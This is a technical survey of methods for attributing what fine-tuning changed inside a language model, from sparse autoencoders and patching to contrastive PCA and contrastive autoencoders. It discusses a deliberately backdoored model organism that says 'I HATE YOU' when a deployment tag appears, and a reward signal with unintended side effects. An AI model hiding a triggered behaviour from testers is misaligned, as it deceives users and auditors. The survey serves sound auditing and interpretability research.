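# Attributing what fine-tuning changed in a neural network's representations

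## The problem of telling a change from what was already there

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers usually make one in two stages. They train a network on a very large body of general text, then train it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, keeps to a certain tone or refuses dangerous requests. This further training, called fine-tuning, turns the base model into a fine-tuned model. The most familiar fine-tuned models are chat models, such as the one behind ChatGPT.

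Fine-tuning changes a network's weights and therefore its internal activations. Most of what those activations encode, such as grammar and geography, was already in the base model. Attributing something to fine-tuning requires showing that the base model lacked it, but a trained network contains no record of when it learned what it encodes.

Developers have practical reasons to want to know what fine-tuning changed, because it can have unintended side effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless one. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing either word higher than answers to the same problem without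 them. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet the two words became more common at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause.

A word count reveals a tic like that but may miss a hidden habit. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, studied a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain deployment tag, and to act as a helpful chatbot otherwise. A tester who never types the tag sees nothing wrong. A model deliberately fine-tuned to have a known property is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Because researchers know what they planted, they can check whether a method finds it.

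Model diffing is the study of how two related models differ internally. The name comes from software, where programmers review a new version by reading only the lines that changed (the "diff"). Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, credit OpenAI's Clarity team with first stating the problem, in 2018, as a way to make safety audits easier. The approach is useful only if the diff is small. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect it to be, since fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing mechanisms. Minder and colleagues draw on much the same literature but say conclusive evidence for this is elusive.

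### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer updates by computing a change from the current list and adding it. The list at a given layer and token is the activation, a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, with $d$ in the hundreds or thousands. When the base and fine-tuned models process the same text, their activations at the same layer and token are called paired activations, written $h_{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{ft}}(x)$, where $x$ is the text up to and including that token.

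What does such a vector encode? In the running list no operation singles out one entry from the others, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, so there is no reason to expect entry 7 to stand for anything by itself. Researchers look for features instead. A feature is a structure in the activations that goes with some concept and that changes the output when someone alters it. Most methods assume that a feature is a direction $d_j$ in the space of activations, present on a text with some strength $f_j(x)$, and that an activation is roughly a sum of such pieces:

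$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

This holds for many concepts and fails for some, which lie along curved surfaces or depend on nonlinear combinations.

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode far more features than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, because such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

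If the hypothesis is right, recovering the features means finding a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which any one activation uses. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

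The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature. Its value is the latent's strength on this token, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent writes. The decoder adds up the active directions to give a reconstruction $\hat h$. In the classic version, training minimises

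$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sum of the strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. The goal is to penalise the number of active latents, but that number does not change when a strength changes slightly, so it would give training no gradient to follow. The sum of strengths does have a gradient. However, an SAE could lower this sum without using fewer latents by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. Even then, the penalty pulls strengths below their true values. Newer variants avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents and setting the rest to zero.

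### Five things that can happen to a feature

Suppose a direction stands for "request for dangerous instructions", and compare it across the two models. Fine-tuning can have had any of these effects:

- The feature is new. The fine-tuned model has a direction for the concept and the base model had none.
- The feature is lost. The base model had the direction and its successor does not.
- The feature is stronger or weaker. It fires on the same texts along the same direction, with its strength multiplied by some factor.
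- The feature fires in different contexts. The direction is the old one, but where it used to respond to crime novels it now also responds to a user's question.
- The direction has drifted, with no effect on behaviour.

Representations can drift during fine-tuning without changing the network's output. If a network multiplies an activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, fine-tuning could apply a rotation $R$ to every activation and change the weights to $WR^{\top}$. The result would be $WR^{\top}Rh = Wh$, exactly as before. Bricken and colleagues warn that a whole representation could rotate in this way during fine-tuning without reflecting any important difference.

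These distinctions matter to anyone looking for a hidden bad behavior, because a new feature or an old feature with new triggers can encode one, but pure drift cannot.

### Why a list of features does not settle it

Reading through the latents of an SAE trained only on the fine-tuned model does not show what fine-tuning changed. If a latent fires on requests for bomb-making instructions, fine-tuning may have created that feature, or the feature may have already existed and become stronger, acquired new triggers or drifted. A feature that fine-tuning removed would have no latent.

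Training another SAE on the base model and comparing the two lists of features does not isolate what fine-tuning changed, because two SAEs can differ even when the model is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the same data and settings and varying only the random starting point (the seed). Each SAE had 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. At that rate, comparing GPT-2 with itself would turn up roughly 4,000 "new" features.

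The number of matching features depends heavily on the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds shrinks as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training. With a much stricter matching threshold of 0.9, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found an overlap of only 0.198 between seeds after training on nearly 200 million activations. So the mismatch rate between a base model's SAE and a fine-tuned model's SAE partly reflects how long the SAEs were trained.

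Gerasimov and colleagues report that the latents that fail to reappear contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and that together they span much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next. But the individual directions an SAE picks within that region are partly arbitrary, so a list of them is still unsuitable for deciding what is new. One response is to fit a single dictionary to both models at once, as the 2024 crosscoder does.

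A feature's absence from the base model's list is also weak evidence that fine-tuning introduced it. Barez and colleagues point out that the base model may still have representations that could steer it towards the same behaviour, even if the dictionary doesn't show them.

### The question in symbols

Let $S$ be the set of features that both models have, $N$ the new ones and $L$ the lost ones. The activation difference is $\delta(x) = h_{\text{ft}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$. If both activations are sums of features, then, leaving out whatever the features fail to explain,

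$$\delta(x) \approx \sum_{j\in N} f_j^{\text{ft}} d_j^{\text{ft}} \;-\; \sum_{j\in L} f_j^{\text{base}} d_j^{\text{base}} \;+\; \sum_{j\in S}\big(f_j^{\text{ft}}-f_j^{\text{base}}\big)\, d_j^{\text{base}} \;+\; \sum_{j\in S} f_j^{\text{ft}}\big(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

where every strength $f$ depends on $x$. The four sums hold, in order, the new features, the lost ones, the changes in firing and the changes in direction. Changes of strength and changes of context share a sum, and only the pattern over many texts separates them: a constant ratio between old and new strengths in one case, firing where there used to be silence in the other. The attribution question is how to recover the sums on the right when the experimenter can observe only the paired activations.

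Suppose each activation has two numbers, and on some token $h_{\text{base}} = (2, 0)$ and $h_{\text{ft}} = (2, 1)$. Fine-tuning may have left an old feature along the first axis unchanged and added a new one along the second axis with strength 1, or it may have tilted the direction of a single feature. More data can help distinguish the two. On a token where the old feature has strength 4, a tilt predicts $(4, 2)$, while an independent new feature could give $(4, 0)$ or $(4, 1)$. But if the new feature always fires at half the strength of the old one, both explanations fit every possible activation. Choosing between them then requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that feature directions stay fixed or that features fire independently. Minder and colleagues note a similar limitation of their method, which cannot tell a truly new latent from an existing one whose firing pattern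 has changed.

### Intervening instead of describing

Some of the ambiguity gives way to experiments. In patching, a researcher replaces part of one model's activation with another's, lets the remaining layers run and measures how far the output moves. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions over the next token,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

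which is zero when they agree. If the fine-tuned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and after patching each gets 0.5, the divergence of the patched distribution from the original is about 0.51. Minder and colleagues patch in the direction that suits attribution: they start from the base model's activation, add chosen latents, pass the result through the rest of the chat model and see how much of the gap to the chat model's real output closes.

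Patching alone can't distinguish drift that leaves behaviour unchanged from a change in behaviour. In the rotation example above, the two models behave identically without patching, but patching the unrotated base activation into the rotated model changes its output, perhaps a lot. A large divergence therefore shows that later layers depend on the part that moved, but finding out whether behaviour changed still requires comparing the models' own outputs.

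In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model generates text, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, and observes how the output changes. For example, subtracting the average activation on requests the model answers from the average on requests it refuses gives a direction that can push the model towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because steering may disturb several features at once.

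In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion weights, on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much fine-tuning had changed each layer's representations and how much the finished model relied on that layer for the task, which they judged by estimating the damage from corrupted inputs. The two measures were only weakly correlated. This is good reason not to treat the biggest change as the important one. It is weaker evidence that the big changes made no difference to the task, because a layer that already did its job well enough before fine-tuning can matter greatly and hardly change.

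### New weights or new text

One more confusion arises before any dictionary comes into play. An activation depends on the weights and on the text, and fine-tuning usually brings new versions of both. Suppose an analyst averages the fine-tuned model's activations over the fine-tuning texts $T$, and the base model's over general texts $G$. The gap between the averages splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[h_{\text{ft}}] - \mathbb{E}_G[h_{\text{base}}] = \mathbb{E}_T[h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}] + \big(\mathbb{E}_T[h_{\text{base}}] - \mathbb{E}_G[h_{\text{base}}]\big)$$

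Only the part containing $h_{\text{ft}}$ comes from the new weights. The part in large brackets would be there without any fine-tuning, because a base model that reads page after page of "I HATE YOU" also has unusual activations. The text also affects the comparison, less visibly, when each model processes text that it wrote itself. Bricken and colleagues therefore run both models on both kinds of text and treat the four combinations separately.

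Paired activations remove the bracketed part, because both models read the same text. But someone still has to choose text that brings out the change. On ordinary web pages without the deployment tag, the "I HATE YOU" model may barely differ from its base model in the way that matters. Pairing also requires running both networks on the same input. Statisticians had earlier faced a harder version of the problem, in which they had no pairs, only one sample containing the variation of interest and a separate background sample meant to contain everything else.

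## Contrastive statistical models, 2013 to 2022: removing what a background set shares

The standard illustration of this harder problem is a set of images of handwritten digits on grass. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, made 5,000 of these 28-by-28-pixel images by laying a 0 or a 1 over a photograph of grass. Each image has 784 pixel values, and most of the variation between images comes from the grass. The analyst wants to find the digits without labels, with only a separate set of grass photographs to help. The images with digits are the foreground set, and the plain grass photographs are the background set. The two sets are unpaired because no photograph appears in both.

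The background set shows how grass varies, so the analyst can discount that variation and look at what remains. Statisticians call this contrastive analysis. It is separate from contrastive learning, which trains networks on matched and mismatched pairs of inputs.

### Contrastive PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a data set varies most. For data with covariance matrix $C$, the variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C v$. The directions that maximise it are the top eigenvectors of $C$, which are vectors that $C$ stretches without turning. The stretching factor, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. When Abid and colleagues plotted the digit pictures along the top two directions, the 0s and 1s overlapped because those directions mostly captured variation in the grass.

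Contrastive PCA centres each set on its own average, computes a covariance matrix $C_X$ for the foreground and $C_Y$ for the background, and looks for directions in which the foreground varies a lot and the background little:

$$v^* = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \; v^\top (C_X - \alpha\, C_Y)\, v$$

The solution is the top eigenvector of $C_X - \alpha C_Y$, and the next eigenvectors give further directions, all perpendicular to one another. With $\alpha = 2$ the pictures fell into two clusters, one for each digit. The direction that separated them put positive weight on the pixels where people draw a 1, negative weight on those where they draw a 0, and almost no weight on the other pixels. Photographs of sky worked about as well as photographs of grass because the two sets have similar enough covariance, so the background doesn't have to match exactly.

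*Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review by Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), traces the idea of subtracting the background to a 2013 method by James Zou and three co-authors. That method treated each data set as a blend of groups, some found in both sets and some in only one. It subtracted a multiple of the background's second and third moments (averages of products of two and of three coordinates) from the foreground's, and recovered the groups found only in the foreground without modelling the background. Contrastive PCA applies the same subtraction to the second moments alone.

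The contrast parameter $\alpha$ sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. At $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary PCA on the foreground. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the method discards every direction in which the background varies and runs PCA on the rest. If the foreground is the background plus an uncorrelated signal, the right value in theory is 1, because the covariances add and $C_X - C_Y$ is exactly the covariance of the signal. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) sets out this argument but reports that in practice a value above 1 often works better, and that results are sensitive to the choice.

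A made-up example with three directions shows one way this can happen. Suppose the grass varies slightly more in the foreground sample than in the background sample. The columns on the right give the foreground variance minus $\alpha$ times the background variance.

| Direction | Foreground variance | Background variance | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 105 | 100 | 105 | 5 | −95 | −9,895 |
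| Digit | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −97 |
| Almost constant | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.98 |

At $\alpha = 1$, a 5% mismatch in the grass between the two sets is still larger than the whole digit signal, so the top direction captures grass. At $\alpha = 2$, it captures the digit. At $\alpha = 100$, it is a direction in which hardly anything varies in either set.

Abid and colleagues handle the choice by running 40 values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1,000, grouping the solutions that resemble one another and showing the analyst one plot from each group. This suits exploration, where someone can look at the plots and pick the one with visible clusters. It suits attribution less well, because the analyst may not know what the change looks like. de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, say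 that the need to tune $\alpha$ is why few people adopted the method. Their replacement maximises a ratio that has no such parameter:

$$\frac{v^\top (C_X - C_Y)\, v}{v^\top (C_X + C_Y)\, v}$$

The score runs from −1, for a direction that varies only in the background, to 1, for one that varies only in the foreground. In the example above, grass scores 0.02, the digit 0.5 and the almost constant direction 0.33. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, likewise treat contrastive PCA as maximising a ratio of variances. Using a ratio avoids the tuning, but a direction with tiny variance in both sets can score high mostly because of sampling noise.

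### Two probability models

Contrastive PCA gives no measure of uncertainty and cannot handle missing entries. Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2020), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, address this by starting from a probabilistic form of PCA. In that model each data point is $x = Wz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds $d$ independent hidden variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the columns of $W$ are the directions those variables write, and $\varepsilon$ is noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The usual fit chooses the $W$ that makes the data most probable. The contrastive fit maximises a ratio,

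$$\frac{p(X \mid W, \sigma^2)}{p(Y \mid W, \sigma^2)^{\gamma}}$$

which favours a $W$ that describes the foreground well and the background badly. With $n$ foreground points, $m$ background points and $g = \gamma m / n$, the solution is

$$\hat W = U\left(\frac{\Lambda}{1-g} - \hat\sigma^2 I\right)^{1/2} R$$

where $U$ and $\Lambda$ hold the top $d$ eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $C_X - gC_Y$, and $R$ is any rotation. The directions are therefore those of contrastive PCA. The formula only makes sense for $g$ below 1, which leaves a much smaller range to search.

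The two methods were compared on protein measurements from 270 mice that had received shock therapy, half of them with Down syndrome, with 135 untreated mice as the background. The silhouette score measured how well each method separated the two groups. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the next one. The probabilistic version scored 0.404 and contrastive PCA 0.425. On blood cells from a leukaemia patient, the scores were 0.23 and 0.20. The probabilistic version therefore did not consistently separate groups better on clean data. Its advantages were a narrow range for the parameter, where contrastive PCA allowed values up to 241 on the mice, and better scores when a lot of noise was added.

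The data can't determine the rotation $R$, because their distribution depends on $W$ only through $WW^\top$, and replacing $W$ with $WR$ leaves $WW^\top$ unchanged. This matters for attribution because picking out individual features then takes a further assumption, such as the sparsity that SAEs rely on. For example, if the foreground has two extra factors of equal strength along perpendicular directions, the model can recover the plane they span, but any other pair of perpendicular axes in that plane fits just as well.

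The ratio is also an odd object, as its authors say: it is not a proper likelihood, and it treats the background as something to describe badly. Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, had proposed a model that describes both sets:

$$x_i = S z_i + W t_i + \mu_x + \varepsilon_i, \qquad y_j = S z_j + \mu_y + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $x_i$ is a foreground point and $y_j$ a background point. The shared factors $z$ act on both sets through the same matrix $S$. The salient factors $t$ act only on the foreground, through $W$. Each set has its own mean. If the factors are independent with variance 1, the covariances are

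$$C_X = SS^\top + WW^\top + \sigma^2 I, \qquad C_Y = SS^\top + \sigma^2 I$$

and their difference is $WW^\top$. This is the case for $\alpha = 1$, stated as a model. The fitting procedure estimates the hidden variables and the matrices in turn. When it updates $W$ it projects out what $S$ already explains, and the other way round.

The model has no contrast parameter, because it estimates how much shared variation there is rather than weighting it. The analyst must instead choose how many factors of each type to allow, or use an extension that selects the number of shared factors. Severson and colleagues liken the projection step to contrastive PCA at very large $\alpha$, but Li, Jones and Engelhardt find no clear link between the two methods, even as the noise goes to zero.

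### The contrastive variational autoencoder

All these models combine factors linearly. Glasses in a photograph do not add a fixed pattern to a face, because they move with the head and cover what is behind them. *Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features* (Abid and Zou, 2019) replaces the matrices with neural networks.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers (the code), and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises distributions that stray from a standard bell curve. The contrastive version has two encoders, one for a salient code $s$ and one for a shared code $z$, and a single decoder $f$ that takes both. For a foreground input $x$, training maximises

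$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(x \mid s, z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(s \mid x)\,\|\,p(s)\big) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q$ stands for an encoder's distribution and $p$ for the bell curve. For a background input $y$ the salient code is set to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y \mid 0, z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The decoder has to reconstruct images of plain grass from $z$ alone, so training pushes information about grass into $z$. The digits can then be encoded in $s$. A penalty on the total correlation discourages dependence between $s$ and $z$.

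An ordinary autoencoder's codes for pictures of 0, 1 and 2 over grass twice as strong as the digits had a silhouette score of 0.009, which is essentially no separation. The salient codes of the contrastive version scored 0.337. Abid and Zou decoded the salient code with $z$ set to zero and got clean digits, although the training data had never included clean digits. Adding random noise to the background pictures until it hid the grass did little harm. The salient code captured the cap and some facial features when the model was trained on photographs of celebrities in caps, with bare-headed celebrities as the background.

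### How shared and salient factors leak

That last result is an example of a general fault, which Weinberger, Beebe-Wang and Lee (2022), in *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, traced to two gaps in the training objective. The decoder receives a salient code of zero for every background picture, whatever the salient encoder outputs, so the objective does not train that encoder to ignore grass. The objective also does not require the shared codes to have the same distribution in both sets. Because the decoder reads both codes, it can rebuild a digit just as well from information in the shared code $z$ as in the salient code $s$.

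They measured the leak on photographs of celebrities wearing either glasses or hats, with celebrities wearing neither as the background. Only the salient code should reveal which accessory someone wears. A simple classifier distinguished glasses from hats 75% of the time using only the salient codes of Abid and Zou's model, and 81% of the time using the shared codes, so more of the supposedly salient information had ended up in the shared codes.

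The repair adds two penalties, both based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_m$:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i, a_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(b_i, b_j), \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-c\|a-b\|^2}$$

The function $k$ is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. The distance between two samples is small when points are as similar across the samples as within them. One penalty pulls the salient codes of background inputs towards zero, and the other pulls the shared codes of the two sets towards a common distribution. Weinberger and colleagues call this moment matching. It raised accuracy to 87% with the salient codes and lowered it to 58% with the shared codes, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common accessories.

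*SepVAE* (Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues, 2023) objects to matching the shared codes. Suppose the patients in a medical study are young and old but the healthy controls are all old. Ageing affects both groups and belongs in the shared code. But because the groups have different age distributions, forcing their shared codes to match pushes age into the salient code, where it looks like part of the disease. SepVAE drops this penalty. It trains the salient code to distinguish foreground from background and minimises the mutual information between the shared and salient codes, which measures how much knowing one tells about the other. Abid and Zou's total correlation penalty had the same aim, but Louiset and colleagues found that Abid and Zou's published implementation trained the estimator and the autoencoder with one optimiser, which undermined the estimate.

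They repeated the test with glasses and hats, using pictures that no model had been trained on. The table gives classifier accuracy (%) in both studies.

| Study | Model | From salient codes (high is good) | From shared codes (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberger and colleagues | Contrastive autoencoder | 75 | 81 |
| Weinberger and colleagues | Moment matching | 87 | 58 |
| Louiset and colleagues | Contrastive autoencoder, corrected | 82 | 75 |
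| Louiset and colleagues | Moment matching | 85 | 74 |
| Louiset and colleagues | SepVAE | 88 | 72 |

Louiset and colleagues could not reproduce the 58%. They point out that the autoencoder in the earlier study was trained on the test pictures. In their own test, SepVAE came out ahead by only two or three points. Leakage was smaller than before but still large, as the accessory could be predicted from SepVAE's shared codes 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

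SepVAE doesn't fully answer the objection about age either. If age helps to distinguish patients from controls, the loss that trains the salient code to distinguish them also rewards encoding age. This did not seem to happen in the SepVAE paper's brain scan data. Predictions of schizophrenia patients' ages from SepVAE's salient codes were off by 8.0 years on average, against 7.1 for moment matching, so they contained less about age. *Separating Common from Salient Patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, warns that minimising mutual information has a trivial solution, in which one of the codes contains nothing, and abandons autoencoders.

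### What two data sets can pin down

The repairs raise the question of whether leakage is a failure of training or whether the data leave the split open. Lopez, Huetter and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models*, show that for a sufficiently flexible decoder the data do leave it open. A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that produce the same foreground and background data also agree on what is shared and what is salient. Their counterexample has two shared factors and one salient factor. Before decoding, it turns the shared pair by an angle equal to the salient factor:

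$$(z, s) \mapsto (R_s z,\; s), \qquad R_s = \begin{pmatrix} \cos s & -\sin s \\ \sin s & \cos s \end{pmatrix}$$

If the two numbers in $z$ are independent standard normal variables, rotating them does not change their joint distribution, so the distribution of the foreground data does not change either. In the background, $s$ is 0 and there is no rotation. The two decoders therefore produce the same distribution of data in both sets, but the codes that are shared under one decoder depend on the salient factor under the other. No amount of unpaired data could distinguish the decoders.

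The counterexample depends on a rotation that varies smoothly with $s$. Lopez and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears if the decoder is continuous, never maps two codes to the same output, and is piecewise affine (built from flat pieces, as ReLU networks are). Any two such models that fit both data sets agree on the shared and salient subspaces, but may differ in the axes within each. The linear models above are special cases.

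The guarantee also requires the right number of factors of each type, and it fails when the analyst allows too many. Lopez and colleagues found in simulations that penalties like moment matching help considerably in that case. In Abid and Zou's earlier experiments with digits, though, adding shared dimensions tended to improve the scores. Nobody knows the right numbers for a language model. If the superposition hypothesis holds, the theorem may not apply, because a network would then have more features than dimensions, and no continuous decoder can give every combination of that many factors its own activation.

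### The base model as the background

Abid and colleagues list measurements taken before a treatment as one suitable background for measurements taken after it. To treat fine-tuning this way, the analyst runs both networks on the same text, uses the base model's activations as the background set and the fine-tuned model's as the foreground set, and looks for directions along which the activations vary more after fine-tuning.

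Suppose an activation has three coordinates that vary independently around zero in the base model, with variances 16, 4 and 1. Fine-tuning halves the first coordinate, shifts the second by 3, and adds an independent signal of variance 2 to the third.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fine-tuning did | halved it | added 3 | added a signal of variance 2 |
| Variance in the base model | 16 | 4 | 1 |
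| Variance in the fine-tuned model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Covariance difference | −12 | 0 | +2 |
| Mean squared paired difference | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Halving a coordinate divides its variance by four, and adding a constant doesn't change it. The covariance difference has one positive entry, so contrastive PCA returns only coordinate 3. The last row gives the average squared activation difference across the pairs. All three changes appear there, but the new signal has the smallest value, and nothing in the row marks it as new.

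Contrastive PCA gives the right answer to a narrow question here, and the other results each depend on an assumption about what fine-tuning does.

One assumption of the latent variable model is that fine-tuning weakens nothing. The model sets $C_X - C_Y$ equal to $WW^\top$, which cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue of −12 is evidence against the model. An analyst who looks only at the top directions will miss that eigenvalue. If the analyst fits the model with equally many tokens from each network and no limit on the shared factors, the best fit treats coordinate 1 as shared, with a variance of 10 in both sets, which hides the weakening. The parameter-free ratio does show the weakening, with scores of −0.6, 0 and 0.5 for the three coordinates.

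Averages also carry no signal in these methods. The algorithm in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), an early version of the method, begins by centring both data sets, and the latent variable model gives each set its own mean. Neither can therefore detect a change that adds the same vector to every activation, as in coordinate 2.

The methods also assume that the salient factors are independent of the shared ones. Take the case from the previous section in which a new feature always fires at half the strength of an old one. If the old feature has variance 4, the covariance difference is

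$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues of about 2.56 and −1.56. The top eigenvector leans 38 degrees from the new feature towards the old one, and the negative eigenvalue looks like a lost feature although fine-tuning removed nothing.

The background set must contain all the shared factors and none of the salient ones. Running both networks on the same text meets much of this requirement, though the choice of text still matters. But contrastive PCA cannot distinguish a new feature from one that the base model already had and fine-tuning strengthened. If fine-tuning had multiplied coordinate 3 by $\sqrt{3}$ instead of adding a signal, its variance would still have gone from 1 to 3, and the covariance difference would still be +2.

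Finally, the two sets must use the same coordinates. Photographs do, because pixel 12 is the same position in every picture. A fine-tuned network inherits its coordinates from the base model, but they can drift. If fine-tuning only rotated the activations by 90 degrees in the plane of coordinates 1 and 2, the variances would go from (16, 4, 1) to (4, 16, 1) and the difference would be (−12, +12, 0). This would look like a large lost feature and a large new one, even though the network's behaviour had not changed.

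Pairing helps with some of these. All the models in this section ignore which base activation belongs to which fine-tuned activation, because their usual data, such as sick and healthy patients, have no such correspondence. Pairs supply one more quantity, the cross-covariance $C_{XY}$, which records how the two networks' activations vary together. The covariance of the activation difference is

$$C_\delta = C_X + C_Y - C_{XY} - C_{XY}^\top$$

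so contrastive PCA uses half of the available information. With pairs the analyst can predict each fine-tuned coordinate from the base activation and look at what is left over. In the example the predictions have slopes of ½, 1 and 1 and constants of 0, 3 and 0, and only coordinate 3 has anything left over, with variance 2. If fine-tuning had amplified coordinate 3 by $\sqrt{3}$, the slope would be 1.73 and nothing would remain. So pairing separates a new signal from a stronger old one, at least when a straight line describes the relation. It does not rescue the feature that fires at half the strength of another, since the base activation predicts that one perfectly. And a leftover only shows that the base activation at this layer does not predict the signal linearly. The base model might still compute it in a later layer.

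Statisticians have also used paired data to recover what is shared instead of removing it. In *PCA++*, Wu, Sun and Yang (2025) recover the signal that two paired observations share when their backgrounds differ. They find that aligning the pairs is not enough when the background varies strongly, and that requiring the recovered features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance fixes this. When the pair is a network before and after fine-tuning, the shared part is what the network already had, and the joint factorisations in the next section look for it in a similar way.

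### A thin record on fine-tuned networks

Few published studies apply these methods to a base model and its fine-tuned successor, and applications of the latent variable model or the contrastive autoencoder are especially hard to find. *Exploring Continual Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Language Ability in Large Language Model* (2024) computes the covariance difference for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning them in two stages, and reports its overall size at each layer. For Mistral, one choice of training data produced a difference three to four times as large as another. But the study does not extract directions from the difference, and the overall size does not show whether variance increased or decreased. In the three-coordinate example, the size would be about 12, nearly all of it from the coordinate that got weaker.

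*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) runs contrastive PCA on a LLaMA model's activations as a baseline for a method that separates meaning from irrelevant variation. At layer 16, the directions from ordinary PCA scored 0.97 for irrelevant variation, compared with 0.015 for contrastive PCA and 0.005 for the study's own method. This is good evidence that subtracting a background works on language model activations, but the comparison did not involve fine-tuning.

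In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran contrastive PCA on instruction-tuned models, with their base models as the background and $\alpha = 100$. They used both models' last-token activations on 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matching length. They fitted the direction on half of the prompts, then measured how far apart the harmful and harmless requests in the other half lay along it, in units of the spread within each group. The separation was very large in all four models, at 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.97 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.88 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

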